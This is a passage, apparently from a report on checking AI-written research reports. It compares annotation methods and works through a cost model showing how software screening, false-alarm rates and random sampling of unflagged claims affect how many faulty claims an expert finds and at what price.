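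*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for labelling social media posts. A person and a language model label every item separately, and a second person settles conflicts without knowing which label came from the model. This prevents anchoring on the first label, but a person still has to read every item, so the procedure mainly saves the work of a second human annotator. Like other forms of adjudication, it misses errors when both labellers make the same mistake.

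*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes that experts first list the information that matters, and that the model only looks for those points in the answers. For the velatran trial, a cardiologist might list the patients' age, the comparison with warfarin, the two-year period and the difference of one percentage point. The model never proposes a verdict for her to accept. Writing the list takes time, so the method suits a hospital comparing many answers to the same question better than a physician checking a single answer.

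### A budget for one report

Suppose a deep research report has 200 claims, 20 of them faulty. An expert charges $30 an hour and needs 15 minutes per claim, a little less than the estimate for DeepFact's first round. Working unaided, she catches 60% of the faults in the claims she reads.

If she checks 40 claims at random, about four will be faulty, and she will find 60% of those:

40 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 2.4 faults

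Now suppose that software checks all 200 claims first and flags 80% of the faulty ones and 15% of the sound ones:

20 × 0.80 + 180 × 0.15 = 16 + 27 = 43 flags

The expert reads the 43 flagged claims. If she confirms 90% of the 16 flags that are correct, she finds 14.4 faults, six times as many for almost the same amount of reading. The table also includes DeepFact-Eval's price of $1.16 per claim.

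| Design | Claims read | Faults found | Expert's pay | Software | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 40 | 2.4 | $300 | none | $125 |
| Every claim, unaided | 200 | 12 | $1,500 | none | $125 |
| Flagged claims only | 43 | 14.4 | $323 | $232 | $39 |

Screening finds more faults here than even a full unaided check because of the assumption that the expert confirms 90% of true flags but catches only 60% of faults alone. An objection with evidence seems to help, since the DeepFact students accepted 80% of the first agent's correct objections. If the expert confirmed only 60% of true flags, screening would find 9.6 faults, fewer than a full check but four times as many as the random sample.

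She will also reject some sound claims. The DeepFact students accepted 17% of the agent's wrong objections, and at that rate she would reject four or five of the 27 sound claims that the software flagged.

The false-alarm rate largely determines how much she has to read. SAFE had a 59% false-alarm rate in the DeepFact study. At that rate, it would produce about 122 flags on this report, and reading them would cost $915. A checker that costs almost nothing to run can therefore cost more overall than one that costs $232.

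Grouping the claims may be a better way to save money. If DeepFact-Eval's cheaper version performed as it did in the study, it would cost $42 and flag about 31 claims, 11 of them faulty. The expert would then check the flagged claims and find about 10 of the faults, bringing the total cost to $275. This costs less per fault found but leaves 10 faults in the report, compared with five or six for the more expensive screen.

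### When expert and software miss the same faults

After the first screen, the 157 unflagged claims still contain four faults. Reading all 157 would take the expert another 39 hours. She would find 60% of the faults, or 2.4 on average, if her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but none if the faults are subtle ones that she would also miss.

| Design | Claims read | Faults found if mistakes are unrelated | Faults found if she misses the same ones |
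|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims only | 43 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Flagged claims and 40 random others | 83 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| All claims | 200 | 16.8 | 14.4 |

The DeepFact results suggest that the overlap between the students' mistakes and the agent's may be small. Of the 143 hidden test claims, the students at first misjudged 56 and the first agent misjudged 39. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to misjudge about 15 of the same claims (56 × 39 / 143), and the actual number was 16. But this total combines faulty claims that they passed with sound ones that they rejected. If the students mostly passed faulty claims and the agent often rejected sound ones, the total could hide a larger overlap on the faulty claims.

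Checking a random sample of 40 unflagged claims tests whether the software catches 80% of the faults in this report. The 80% figure comes from other claims, and the software may do much worse on a new subject. The sample costs $300 and finds less than one extra fault on average, which would seem a waste of money if finding faults were its only purpose.

Suppose the software flags only 40% of the faults, or eight of the 20. The expert has 35 flags to read and confirms 7.2 faults. If she still believes that the software catches 80%, she will estimate that the report had 7.2 / (0.80 × 0.90) = 10 faults, which is half the true number, and she could not detect the error from the flagged claims alone.

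The other 12 faults are among the 165 unflagged claims. A random sample of 40 would contain about three of them, and she would find 1.7 on average. Scaling this up to 165 claims and allowing for her catch rate gives the right answer:

1.7 × (165 / 40) / 0.60 ≈ 12

The estimate is rough because the expert would find no faults in about one sample in seven. Someone who uses the same software on many reports can combine the samples to get a more reliable figure. The calculation also depends on the expert's catch rate for faults that the software misses. Researchers could measure that rate by planting in her sample some errors that the software has failed to flag.
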